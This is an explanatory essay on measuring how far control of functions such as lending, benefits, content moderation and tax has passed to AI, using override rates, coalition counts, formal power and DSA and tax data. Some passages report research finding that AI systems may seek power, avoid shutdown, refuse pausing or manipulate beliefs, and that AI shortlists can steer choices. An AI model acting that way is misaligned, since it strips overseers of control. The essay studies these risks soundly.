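# Measuring how much control over key societal functions has passed to AI

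## What it means for control of a societal function to pass to AI

*Societal functions* are jobs that society depends on, whoever does them, such as lending, policing, tax collection, content moderation and lawmaking. Each involves many separate decisions. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make some of these decisions and influence others, usually with the authorisation of a bank, ministry or company. Control of a function passes to AI to the extent that AI systems, rather than people, determine the outcomes of its decisions. This is hard to measure, partly because the same software can leave a loan officer in charge or make her redundant, depending on how the bank arranges the work around it.

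### One loan application, four arrangements

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a consumer loan. In the oldest arrangement, a loan officer reviews the applicant's income and debts, perhaps talks to her, and grants or refuses the loan. People can make such decisions badly. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials in the Dutch student grants department once had great freedom in their work and often knew the students personally. One girl received a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew, and a head of department who saw a student drive up to the office concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

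A person can also decide with AI advice. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. To calculate it, SCHUFA groups the applicant with people who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. A bank employee reads the score along with the rest of the file and decides whether to lend.

In another arrangement, AI decides and a person may object. The bank's system grants or refuses the loan by itself, and an employee opens the file only if the applicant complains. When a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing, the European Union's consumer credit directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives the applicant the right to demand an explanation, state her own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. Member states must apply the directive from 20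 November 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

Lastly, AI can decide alone, so that no one the applicant can reach can change the outcome. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits this in principle for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions when a contract requires automation, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but in each case the person must still be able to obtain human intervention. On paper, then, a European lender has to give applicants a way to object.

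In practice, one of these arrangements can easily turn into another. The processing of Dutch student grants went through most of them in about twenty years. The first computers, in the mid-1960s, stored data and printed the officials' decisions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed the decision, and the officials, still formally responsible, did little more than press a button to accept it. From 1986 the computer decided without them, and a person looked at an application only after a formal objection.

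Dutch traffic fines show how weak a right to object can become. Since 1990 cameras and computers have handled most speeding cases from photograph to fine. Drivers could appeal to the public prosecutor, but few did, and the notice did not at first include the collection agency's telephone number. Appeals also achieved less than before, because the new law no longer let prosecutors lower a fine when a driver proved that a road sign had been missing.

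### When a decision counts as automated

An *automated decision* is one that takes effect without a person deciding the individual case, whether the machine applies fixed rules or a learned model. This definition is easy to apply to a speeding fine, but harder to apply to a loan refusal based on a credit score, because someone at the bank usually signs the refusal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it, the agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".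 Given this finding, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score was produced.

The ruling also matters for measurement. A measure based on who signed the decision would count the refusal of OQ's loan as human, while one based on what determined the outcome would count it as automated. Applying the CJEU's test requires knowing how often the lender departs from the score, which its organisation chart does not show.

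### Use, delegation and loss of control

*Delegation* here means an authorised handover of a decision or task to an AI system. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation goes wrong, uses the term similarly, to mean transferring the authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also requires a transfer of responsibility and accountability, clear roles and boundaries, and some way to establish trust. These requirements describe how delegation ought to go, but they would be too strict as a rule for counting because they would exclude careless handovers, which an observer has most reason to count.

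A bank delegates a decision when it lets an AI system approve small loans, whereas a loan officer who has AI draft her letters is only using it. Even then, the bank keeps control as long as it can see what the system does, correct it and withdraw it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, people start to lose influence through extensive delegation when they grow dependent on the systems and no longer have practical ways to contest or replace them.

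Many proposed measures do not distinguish between these stages. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that they do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. It gives the example of everyone having AI write all of their code, which would not necessarily mean that anyone had lost power in an important sense. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given sector. Interviews are slower than counting users, but user counts alone cannot show whether people have lost power.

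### Rules, predictions, language models and agents

How much control passes to a machine along with a decision depends on the kind of machine. The Dutch computers applied fixed rules, which people had written in advance, to every student alike. Bovens and Zouridis found that the officials' discretion had moved to the system designers, lawyers and IT experts who turned the statute into code, rather than to the machine, because these people had to choose what the statute's vague terms meant. The administrative court later rejected their translation of the rules on travel expenses. So the computer handled the cases, but control of the function stayed with people, although no student ever met them.

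When a bank screens applications with a learned predictive model, developers choose the past data and the outcome to predict, and the bank sets the minimum score for approval. A fitting procedure, rather than a person, determines from the data how much each characteristic counts. Some of the discretion therefore lies in statistical patterns that no official selected. People can still change the threshold or retrain the model, but they may be unable to explain why one applicant was rejected and another approved.

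A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, can apply criteria stated in ordinary words instead of numbers. A bank can give it letters and account statements and ask it to judge whether a household can carry a debt. This changes which functions can be automated. Bovens and Zouridis thought that laws with an if/then structure were far better suited to computers than laws that merely list the interests an official must weigh, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would ever be automated as student grants had been. Vague criteria are less of an obstacle to a system that accepts vague instructions than they were to fixed-rule programs.

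An *agent* is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money. If a bank told an agent to clear a backlog of loan applications, the agent might request missing documents, query databases, propose terms and pay out the loans, and it would have to work out most of these steps for itself. *Babysitting AI Agents* observes that agents interpret under-specified instructions, which gives them more discretion over how to carry out a task than earlier software had. The scale of autonomy in *Intelligent AI Delegation* ends with fully autonomous agents, which can pursue any number of sub-goals without checks or permissions. People would have to trust such agents to make moral decisions, and the paper considers present agents severely deficient at this.

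Counting automated decisions doesn't capture any of this. Such a count would show that the Netherlands had handed over almost all control of student grants in 1986. A bank whose AI agents decide a tenth of its loans on loosely worded instructions may have given more control to AI than an agency whose fixed program decides every case.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Much of the demand for measurement comes from the hypothesis of *gradual disempowerment*, which holds that people could lose influence over society through many small handovers to AI, with no seizure of power. Kulveit and co-authors set it out in January 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted a version as a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they needed people's work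 and participation. AI would remove that need by offering a more competitive substitute in almost every function, and those who declined it would lose out to those who adopted it. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Voting and consumer choice would weaken at the same time, and losses in one domain would speed up losses in the others until people could no longer undo them.

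Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this scenario too mechanical. He argues that it contains only feedback that makes matters worse and depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in the history of technology people have organised, resisted and changed course. He expects the future to branch and sometimes to reverse, although he also counts lock-in among the mechanisms. The court rulings on travel expenses and on SCHUFA are small examples of such resistance, but their effect was limited. Computers still handled student grants when Bovens and Zouridis wrote, and the CJEU attached conditions to scoring without returning the decision to the loan officer.

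The dispute is partly empirical. If Jedlička is right, people should override AI more often, or withdraw systems and take work back, as delegation spreads and its effects become visible. If Kulveit and co-authors are right, delegation should keep growing while these corrections become rarer and harder to make. Nobody currently has the time series needed to distinguish the two.

There are reasons to want those figures even without accepting the hypothesis. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American policy institute, points out that each handover may be sensible by itself, but thousands or millions of them can add up to a situation in which no human really decides anything. He would track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks fall under an AI system's authority. Evaluators already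 test new models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they have had no comparable test for how a model affects human decision-making. RAND is developing "agency audits" to supply one. The matter is more pressing for armed forces because, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns, small losses of control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded their authority.

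### What to count

Kulveit and co-authors proposed a first list of measures.

- **Economic:** AI's share of GDP, as distinct from the shares of labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes; and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision.
- **Cultural:** the proportion of widely consumed content that AI primarily creates, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems become.
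- **Political:** the complexity of legislation, as a stand-in for whether people can still understand it; the part AI plays in legal processes and policymaking; and how far democratic procedures still influence outcomes.

These four measures differ in how directly they bear on control. AI could produce a large share of GDP under close human direction, so that share measures economic weight more than who decides. Unsupervised spending is a more direct measure, and payment records could in principle show it. The fraction of corporate decisions made primarily by AI is the right thing to measure, but it raises the same difficulty as OQ's loan, because someone has to determine when AI "primarily" made a decision that a manager signed. Legislative complexity is the weakest measure, because laws can become harder to read without any control passing to AI. The Dutch statute of 1986 set out the assessment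 of student grants in great detail, and Bovens and Zouridis expected computerisation to push agencies towards more and more formal rules, but the programs involved were fixed and written by people.

In April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) wrote in the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, and they offered metrics of their own. The closest thing to large-scale data is about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with AI assistants and found, among other patterns, that some users treated the assistant as an authority and some appeared to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. How people use assistants in their own lives reveals little about how much control AI has over institutions such as banks or tax offices.

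For institutions the possible indicators fall into four families.

| Family | What it covers | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | How many of a function's decisions AI makes | Loans that the system grants or refuses with no officer deciding the case |
| Autonomy of deployed agents | How far an agent acts without human instruction or approval | Whether an agent may pay out a loan or only prepare the file |
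| Audit and override | Whether people can examine AI decisions, notice the wrong ones and reverse them | Refusals that a reviewer overturns |
| Reversibility | Whether people could take the function back at bearable cost and within a useful time | Whether the bank still employs people who can assess credit without the system |

A system can score high on one family of measures and low on another. After 1986 the Dutch student grants computer scored close to the maximum on share of decisions but very low on autonomy, because it could do only what its programmers had specified. Students could object, and a court rejected part of the code. The change would have been hard to reverse, because the agency had kept only a few of its old-style officials, all in the objections and appeals department. To decide every application by hand again, it would have had to rebuild the workforce it had let go.

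## Formal authority and real authority over decisions

The lender that refused OQ's loan was free to ignore her SCHUFA score, so the decision was formally its own. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. Its examples involve only people. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. A country's president has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

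### A superior and an adviser

Aghion and Tirole explain the gap between formal and real authority mainly by differences in what people know. In their model, a superior chooses a project with help from an adviser. (They call the two "principal" and "agent", but "adviser" avoids confusion with AI agents.) The projects look alike at first, and for each of the two people at least one project would be very harmful. Each person investigates and learns either what every project would bring or nothing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the adviser with probability e.

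A superior who knows the projects picks the one she likes best, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser knows them, she accepts his recommendation, because an uninformed choice could be disastrous and his favourite will probably suit her reasonably well. If neither knows them, no project goes ahead. So although the adviser never has the right to decide, he determines the outcome in (1 − E) × e of cases, where E is the probability that the superior knows the projects and e is the probability that the adviser does.

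Suppose a benefits office requires a reviewer to approve every recommendation its AI system makes. She has time to study one case in ten, so E is 0.1. The system has a recommendation for every case, so e is 1. The AI then settles (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 90% of cases, even though it has no formal authority and the reviewer signs off on all of them. A human adviser who reached a view in only half the cases would settle 45% under the same reviewer.

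Both probabilities are easy to overstate. E is the chance that the reviewer knows enough to choose for herself, and opening the file may not tell her enough. If she reads only the AI's summary and can't check it, her real E may be far below 0.1. The model also assumes that an adviser who knows nothing admits it, whereas a language model may give a confident recommendation on a case it has misread. Setting e to 1 therefore measures how often the AI's recommendation decides the outcome, which may include cases where the recommendation is wrong.

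The 90% also doesn't measure how much the reviewer loses. Aghion and Tirole use a number α, between 0 and 1, for how well the adviser's favourite option serves the superior compared with her own. If α is 0.9, the reviewer in the example can expect 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 91% of the benefit she would get by studying every case (ignoring the effort of studying). If α is 0.5, she can expect 55%. The AI has the same amount of control in both cases, but the reviewer loses 9% of the benefit in the first and 45% in the second.

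### Why reviewers look less

In the same model, a good adviser gives the superior a reason to stop checking. If she doesn't study a case, she can expect αe of the full benefit, so studying it gains her 1 − αe. If α is 0.9, studying a case gains her 0.55 of the full benefit with a human adviser who has a view half the time, but only 0.10 with an AI that always has a recommendation. The gain falls by more than four-fifths, while the effort of studying a case stays the same. A sensible superior will then study fewer cases, and the AI's share will rise above 90% even if no one is careless or deceived.

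Workload and urgency also shift real authority to subordinates. A superior with many subordinates can learn less about each proposal, and one who has to decide quickly investigates only superficially. Aghion and Tirole give the example of an external examiner who first sees a thesis when it is finished and usually has to accept it. Reviewers of an AI system are routinely in the same position when it produces recommendations faster than they can read them.

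Human advisers work harder to find good projects when they expect less interference, so this loss of control has a benefit. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-designed organisation always overloads its superiors to some degree. An AI system that does the same computation on every case, whether or not reviewers reject its output, would not work harder if they interfered less, so the benefits office would lose control and save only the reviewer's time.

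Some arrangements let the adviser act first and the superior reverse the decision afterwards. She will do so only when leaving the mistake in place would be worse than undoing it. If undoing a loan costs a bank €500, the bank will keep every loan on which it expects to lose less than that, although it has the right to cancel them all. Similarly, how much control applicants get from the European right to a review of an automated credit decision depends partly on how much time and trouble a complaint takes.

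### Reading an override rate

Aghion and Tirole regard measuring real authority as an unsolved problem, but they suggest counting how many subordinates each superior has, using questionnaires, checking afterwards whom the decisions benefited, or finding out whom people in the organisation try to win over. In hiring, the last approach would mean checking whether applicants write their CVs for the manager or for the screening software.

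They also suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that the count has to correct for self-censorship, because a subordinate who knows that his preferred project won't go through may never propose it. The same problem affects the *override rate*, the share of AI decisions or recommendations that people reverse. Reviewers in two offices might both reverse 1% of recommendations. In the first office, nobody reads the files. In the second, developers have trained the system on years of the reviewers' own decisions, so it recommends what they would have chosen anyway. People's judgement still determines most outcomes in the second office but hardly any in the first.

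In a third office with the same 1%, reviewers might disagree with many small decisions but let them pass to save their interventions for cases that matter. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping because the superior knows what she is letting through, but her approvals look the same in a log. Telling the three offices apart requires other evidence, such as how long reviewers spend on each file or whether they notice planted errors.

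### Counting coalitions

Parliaments, juries and company boards have no single superior and decide as groups. Moon and Boudreaux built their RAND model for group decisions. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. The model's basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a set of decision-makers whose agreement can settle an outcome. In a committee of five that votes by majority, any three or more members form a decisive coalition. A coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would leave it unable to decide, so the committee's minimal coalitions are the groups of exactly three.

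Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- **Distribution of decisive coalitions:** which groups are able to settle decisions.
- **Size of minimal coalitions:** how few members are enough.
- **Composition of minimal coalitions:** whether those members are people, AI systems or both.

Suppose AI systems take over the committee's seats one at a time. The number of minimal coalitions stays at ten, the number of ways to choose three members out of five, but their composition changes.

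| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a five-member committee that decides by majority, the first AI member takes one seat but eliminates six of the ten all-human groups of three that could carry a vote. With two AI members, people still hold a majority, but they can carry a vote on their own only if all three agree. With three AI members, people cannot decide anything without AI support, and the AI members can decide everything without people. Counting the groups that can carry a vote shows that the third AI member transfers the majority, while counting seats would show only three equal steps.

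Replacing a person with an AI system combines two of the model's three *pathways* to lost agency, human disenfranchisement and AI enfranchisement, which affect the metrics differently. Under human disenfranchisement, if two of the five people leave and nobody replaces them, the remaining three decide by a majority of two. All minimal coalitions are still human, but their size has dropped from three to two. Under AI enfranchisement, if the five people stay and two AI systems join them with full votes, a majority takes four of seven. Only five of the 35 minimal coalitions are then all-human, although nobody has lost a seat. Minimal coalitions have also grown from three members to four, which would look like broader participation to anyone who tracked size alone.

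Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The wording of such a rule would affect how many AI members a body could have. In the five-member committee, requiring at least one person in every minimal coalition would allow up to two AI members, but requiring a majority of people in every minimal coalition would allow only one.

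In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Each member can block any decision, and nobody outside the coalition can affect the outcome. People could still be in control in this state. Twelve jurors who must reach a unanimous verdict, for example, are also a single minimal coalition. To tell whether people have lost control, one has to know who the members are and how many kinds of decision they settle. In the end state that Boudreaux described to RAND, AI systems are in control and would have to decide to give power back.

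The committee could come close to that state sooner than one would expect from the table. If its three AI members run on the same model and always vote alike, they win every vote and are in effect the only minimal coalition. Counting by seats would still give ten. An observer could detect the difference only from voting records that show how often the members disagree.

People can vote alike too, if they all follow the same advice. Suppose that the committee has five human members, so all ten minimal coalitions consist of people. Each member receives the same AI recommendation, independently studies one case in ten, and otherwise votes as the AI recommends. Three or more members will have studied the same case less than 1% of the time. In the remaining cases, the members who follow the AI without checking are a majority. If the members discuss each case, and any one who has studied it can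 persuade the rest, the committee follows the AI's advice unexamined in only 59% of cases. But colleagues may also rely on each other to do the work, and Aghion and Tirole find that superiors who share the benefit of a decision each have less reason to investigate it.

### A shortlist of three

*Agenda control*, the third pathway in the RAND model, is power over which options reach the people who choose. Suppose a town can fund one project and receives a hundred proposals. An AI system shortlists three, and five councillors vote on them. The AI has no vote, so the council has the same ten minimal coalitions of three councillors as it would without AI, but the other 97 proposals have no chance of adoption.

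How much this matters depends on how the system selects. Suppose all the councillors would rank the hundred proposals in the same order. If the shortlist contains their top three, they choose the proposal they would have chosen anyway. But if the software's developer favours the one they rank 60th, the system can list it alongside two proposals they like even less, and they will vote for it, perhaps unanimously. A system that knows the councillors' preferences can get any proposal chosen this way except the two they like least.

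A human clerk who drew up the list could do the same, so the AI should be compared with the clerk, not with an ideal in which councillors read everything. The clerk's power wouldn't show up in the composition of coalitions either.

One could extend the count by asking, for each of the hundred proposals, whether any group of councillors could get it adopted. The answer would be no for 97 of them. But whoever did the counting would need the full list, and as Boudreaux told RAND, people don't know about the options an AI has excluded. He calls agenda control "practically invisible" for this reason. Moon and Boudreaux recommend benchmarks that would also measure when AI systems shape which alternatives reach people. An experiment in the town could give some councillors the shortlist and others the full set, then compare their choices.

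### When using AI adds to people's power

The councillors might be glad of the shortlist, since five people who skim a hundred proposals could easily choose worse than five who study three good ones. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that adoption figures can't distinguish such a gain from a loss. Boudreaux is an example. He told RAND that in many ways his agency had grown with AI, because he could now build apps and simulations he never thought he could make. He also writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he would tend to accept whatever it gave him. An adoption survey would record him as a user but miss both the gain and the risk.

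People who worry about gradual disempowerment largely accept the point. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the research priorities of Kulveit and co-authors include distinguishing helpful augmentation from displacement of human influence, and finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised. The open question is what to measure in addition to use.

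Besides interviews, the forum post proposes checking how well people can predict important features of a system's behaviour. It compares an artist who can realise a particular vision with one who prompts an image generator and is more like a curator of its output. A commenter adds that writing sound waves in code can produce any sound but doesn't empower a musician the way a piano does.

A bank could run such a check by giving loan officers fifty applications and asking which ones its system will refuse. Poor predictions would be a bad sign, because an officer who can't anticipate the system's decisions can hardly control them. Good predictions would be weaker evidence about control, since even an applicant may know that the system will refuse her and be unable to change the result. The post acknowledges that this measure concerns prediction more than control.

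It also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, and sending overseers examples they ought to flag to test whether they are rubber-stamping. Self-reports are easy to collect, but Boudreaux expects that losing agency might feel like convenience or relief rather than a loss. If he is right, people could report being satisfied whether or not they had lost agency.

*Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of assistant conversations, comes closer to measuring disempowerment itself. It covers only *situational disempowerment* of individuals, because this was tractable to investigate. It found that the potential for disempowerment became more common over time in data from user feedback, though the cause is unclear.

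### Power as the ability to reach many goals

The post's most technical suggestion is to use a formal definition of power, such as the one in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) by Turner, Smith and colleagues. They studied whether AI systems would tend to seek power, and proved that in many simplified environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown. Their definition of power can describe a person's position equally well.

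It treats the world as a finite set of states. Actions lead from one state to another with known probabilities, and a goal is a list of scores, one for each state. For any goal, one can calculate the best total score that a decision-maker could achieve from where she is now, with later scores discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Her power is the average of these best totals over many possible goals, after two corrections. One subtracts the score of her present state, which she can no longer affect, and the other rescales the total so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

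POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the current state, R(s) is its score under the goal R, and V\*(s) is the highest total score achievable from s. Informally, power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

If each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1, someone stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Someone who can choose between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. A choice among n permanent outcomes gives n/(n + 1), so the councillors would have a power of about 0.99 with all hundred proposals and 0.75 with a shortlist of three. This measure therefore reflects a restriction that the composition of coalitions does not. The calculation assumes that the shortlist is unrelated to what the councillors want, and they would lose nothing if the system always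 kept their favourite on the list.

The result also depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal counted is to stay in a prison cell, the prisoner in that cell has the most power possible by this measure. Turner and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that a state with more options has more power under most ways of shuffling the scores among the states. This helps with abstract comparisons, but citizens' goals are not random, so anyone applying the measure to a real institution would have to decide which goals to count and how heavily to weight them.

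Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes people always choose their best option. In the forum post's example, an AI hands someone a remote control to the universe but doesn't tell her what the buttons do. If there are a hundred buttons and each leads to a different permanent outcome, the formula puts her power at 0.99, because it assumes she always presses the best one. In fact she can only guess, which gives her an average score of 0.5, the same as if she had no choice. A public register of an algorithm's settings that no official understands would be like this remote control. Turner and colleagues relax the assumption of optimal choice in an appendix, but applying a relaxed version to an institution would require knowing how well its people choose.

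The post tells the story as a warning against using such a measure as an AI agent's objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores giving an AI this kind of objective, but with a different metric of human power, which the AI would try to increase and distribute fairly. Many of the resulting incentives looked desirable, but the system might also manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause it. The metric also leaves out people's ability to affect what others can achieve. This is a serious gap for measuring control of societal functions, since judges, tax inspectors and legislators hold their posts largely to exercise that power.

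### What the measures can be computed from

| Measure | Data it requires | What those data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's real authority, (1 − E)e | How often the system has a recommendation, and how often reviewers know enough to decide for themselves | Whether the AI's choices differ from the ones people would have made |
| Composition and size of minimal coalitions | Voting rules and a list of members | Members who copy AI advice, and options that never reached the vote |
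| Formal power | All states, actions and consequences, and a set of goals | How well people understand and use their options |
| Prediction by staff | The system's output on test cases, and staff guesses about it | Whether staff could change the outcome |

Coalition metrics are the easiest to obtain. A bank could calculate them exactly for its credit committee from the committee's own rules. But they would stay the same for years even as the members came to rely on AI for nearly every vote.

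Formal power is hard to calculate for a real institution. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for finite environments that the researcher can describe completely, and they note that most real tasks are only partially observable. For a tax office, a researcher would have to list everything that officials, taxpayers and courts could do, with the probable results of each action. The measure is more useful for working out what a change such as a shortlist does in principle.

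*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a simpler quantity, a number from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence). The paper presents it as conceptual shorthand whose value depends on the assessment chosen. It does not specify how influence is distributed among people, so a country where a few officials controlled everything could receive the same number as one where millions had some say.

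An AI adviser holds some of the real authority over decisions, but not all of it. A benefits office knows how often its AI system makes a recommendation, and its logs show which files reviewers opened and for how long, but not whether they understood what they read. The office could learn more by having reviewers decide a random sample of approved cases again from the original documents, without seeing the AI's recommendation. Suppose the AI settles 90% of cases because reviewers approve its recommendations without studying them, and the fresh decisions differ from the AI's recommendations in 10% of cases, at the same rate for studied and unstudied cases. Then about 9% of all applicants receive a different outcome from the one a person would have given them.

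## The share of decisions made by machines, and how it is counted

The most intuitive indicator of how much control has passed to AI is a fraction: the decisions AI makes, divided by all decisions. To calculate it for a real institution, one has to settle what counts as one decision, how to divide the credit when a person and a machine both contribute, and whether some decisions count for more than others. All three choices appear in the formula

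AI's share = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where n is the number of decisions on the list, each a is the AI's credit for one decision, from 0 to 1, and each w is that decision's weight. The simple fraction is the special case in which all weights are 1 and each decision belongs entirely to a person or entirely to a machine.

### Units, credit and weights

Suppose a bank's software checks a loan applicant's identity, looks for signs of fraud, verifies her income and calculates a score, and a loan officer then decides whether to lend. If each application counts as one decision, the officer made it and the AI's share is 0%. If each step counts as a decision, the AI's share is 80%. The bank could raise that to 86% by splitting the identity check into three steps, though the applicant would notice no difference.

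A more stable unit is an outcome that matters to someone outside the organisation, such as a loan refused, a post removed or a tax bill issued. But counting outcomes misses decisions people make that cover many cases at once. If a manager raises the minimum score for a loan and 5,000 approvals become refusals, the count includes 5,000 machine refusals but not the manager's decision.

OQ's loan raised the problem of who gets credit for a decision, which can change the result just as much. In the benefits office whose reviewer has time to study one case in ten, the AI's share is 0% if credit goes to whoever signs, 90% if it goes to whoever's judgement settled the case, and about 9% if the AI gets credit only for cases that a person would have decided differently.

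Weights matter most when decisions differ greatly in size. Suppose a bank's software approves a million card payments of €40 each, and its board approves one loan of €400 million to an energy company. The software made 99.9999% of the decisions if each counts equally, but 9% if they are weighted by money. Money is a natural weight for a bank, although it may understate the importance of some decisions, such as refusing €300 to someone who can't pay her rent. Weighting a court's decisions would require comparing fines with prison sentences, and comparing whole functions, such as tax and policing, is harder still.

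Automation can also create decisions that no one made before. If people make 100 decisions a year and software adds 900 new ones, the software's share rises from 0% to 90% even though people still make the same 100. A time series should therefore give the number of human decisions as well as the share.

Few institutions publish logs of individual decisions, so for most functions researchers have to rely on surveys of firms or public registers of algorithms. Content moderation, income tax and trading are among the exceptions.

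### Content moderation in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts content must give the user a *statement of reasons*. Online platforms also file these statements in the European Commission's public DSA Transparency Database and indicate whether each decision was fully automated, partially automated or manual. In early September 2026 the database showed 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, and 43% of them were for fully automated decisions.

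That percentage reflects shopping more than public debate. Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Kieran Maynard, who publishes a monthly re-aggregation of the *DSA Transparency Database*, advises readers to pick a platform before adding up the figures. The eight largest social media platforms in the EU filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. If they filed at a similar rate in 2026, they account for about a sixth of the total, so the automated share for social media could differ greatly from 43% without changing the overall figure much.

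Even among social media platforms, the labels are hard to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed all 630 million statements and checked them against the platforms' own transparency reports for the same six months. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual but dated most of them to the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

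Pinterest's labels alone could change the result for the whole group. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partially automated, but its transparency report attributes a very high share to automation alone. TikTok's fully automated decisions make up about 24% of the eight platforms' statements, and adding Pinterest's partially automated decisions would bring the share to about 51%. Which figure is better depends on what "partially" means in practice. If a person bans an image once and software then removes ten thousand copies, a count of removals could reasonably credit them all to either the software or the person.

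The database also lacks many decisions it should contain. Trujillo and colleagues compared the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, a number that should be the same in both sources.

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
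| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| X | none | 20.87 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |

The reports list about 170 million more actions than the database does. TikTok accounts for more than half of the gap, and since it automates most of its decisions, the absence of these records could considerably lower the measured share of automated decisions. Monthly totals can also be misleading about trends. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period and then worked through its backlog, with a median delay of 31 days between decision and filing.

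The label "fully automated" covers any kind of automated system, including a fixed rule that removes listings for a banned product, a program that recognises copies of a known image, and a learned model that judges whether a post is hateful. The count therefore can't show how much discretion the platforms have given to learned models.

Another gap is that platforms owe a statement only when they restrict something. Leaving a post up after software scans it is also a decision, and for most posts it is the only one. Platforms do report some evidence of how good these decisions are. *Recall* is normally the share of violating content that a system catches, and Facebook reported a recall of 52% for its automated moderation alongside an accuracy of 100%. Both figures can be true after rounding, because nearly all content is harmless and a system that removed nothing would still almost always be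 right. YouTube reported a recall of only 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements. These figures are so far apart that YouTube may have calculated them differently.

Statements of reasons describe the original decision, so evidence on reversals must come from other sources. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms out of court, published results for April 2025 to March 2026. When platforms had removed content under their policies on restricted goods and services, it disagreed with about 65% of the decisions it reviewed. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so this figure isn't an error rate for all removals, and it doesn't separate automated removals from manual ones. In the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, the platforms could not or would not supply the content that the centre needed for an independent review.

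### Income tax in Germany

German tax offices track an *Autofallquote* ("automatic case rate"), which usually means the share of returns that the computer assesses without an official working on them. The rate for income tax was 12.9% in 2022, 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024, according to the government's answer to a parliamentary question (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024*, 2025). The answer does not define the term, so the sixteen states may not all count it the same way.

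These figures are much lower than one might expect for a function that depends so heavily on computers. In 2024 taxpayers filed 81.1% of income tax returns electronically. Using that rate to estimate the share of decisions made by machines would overstate it almost fivefold.

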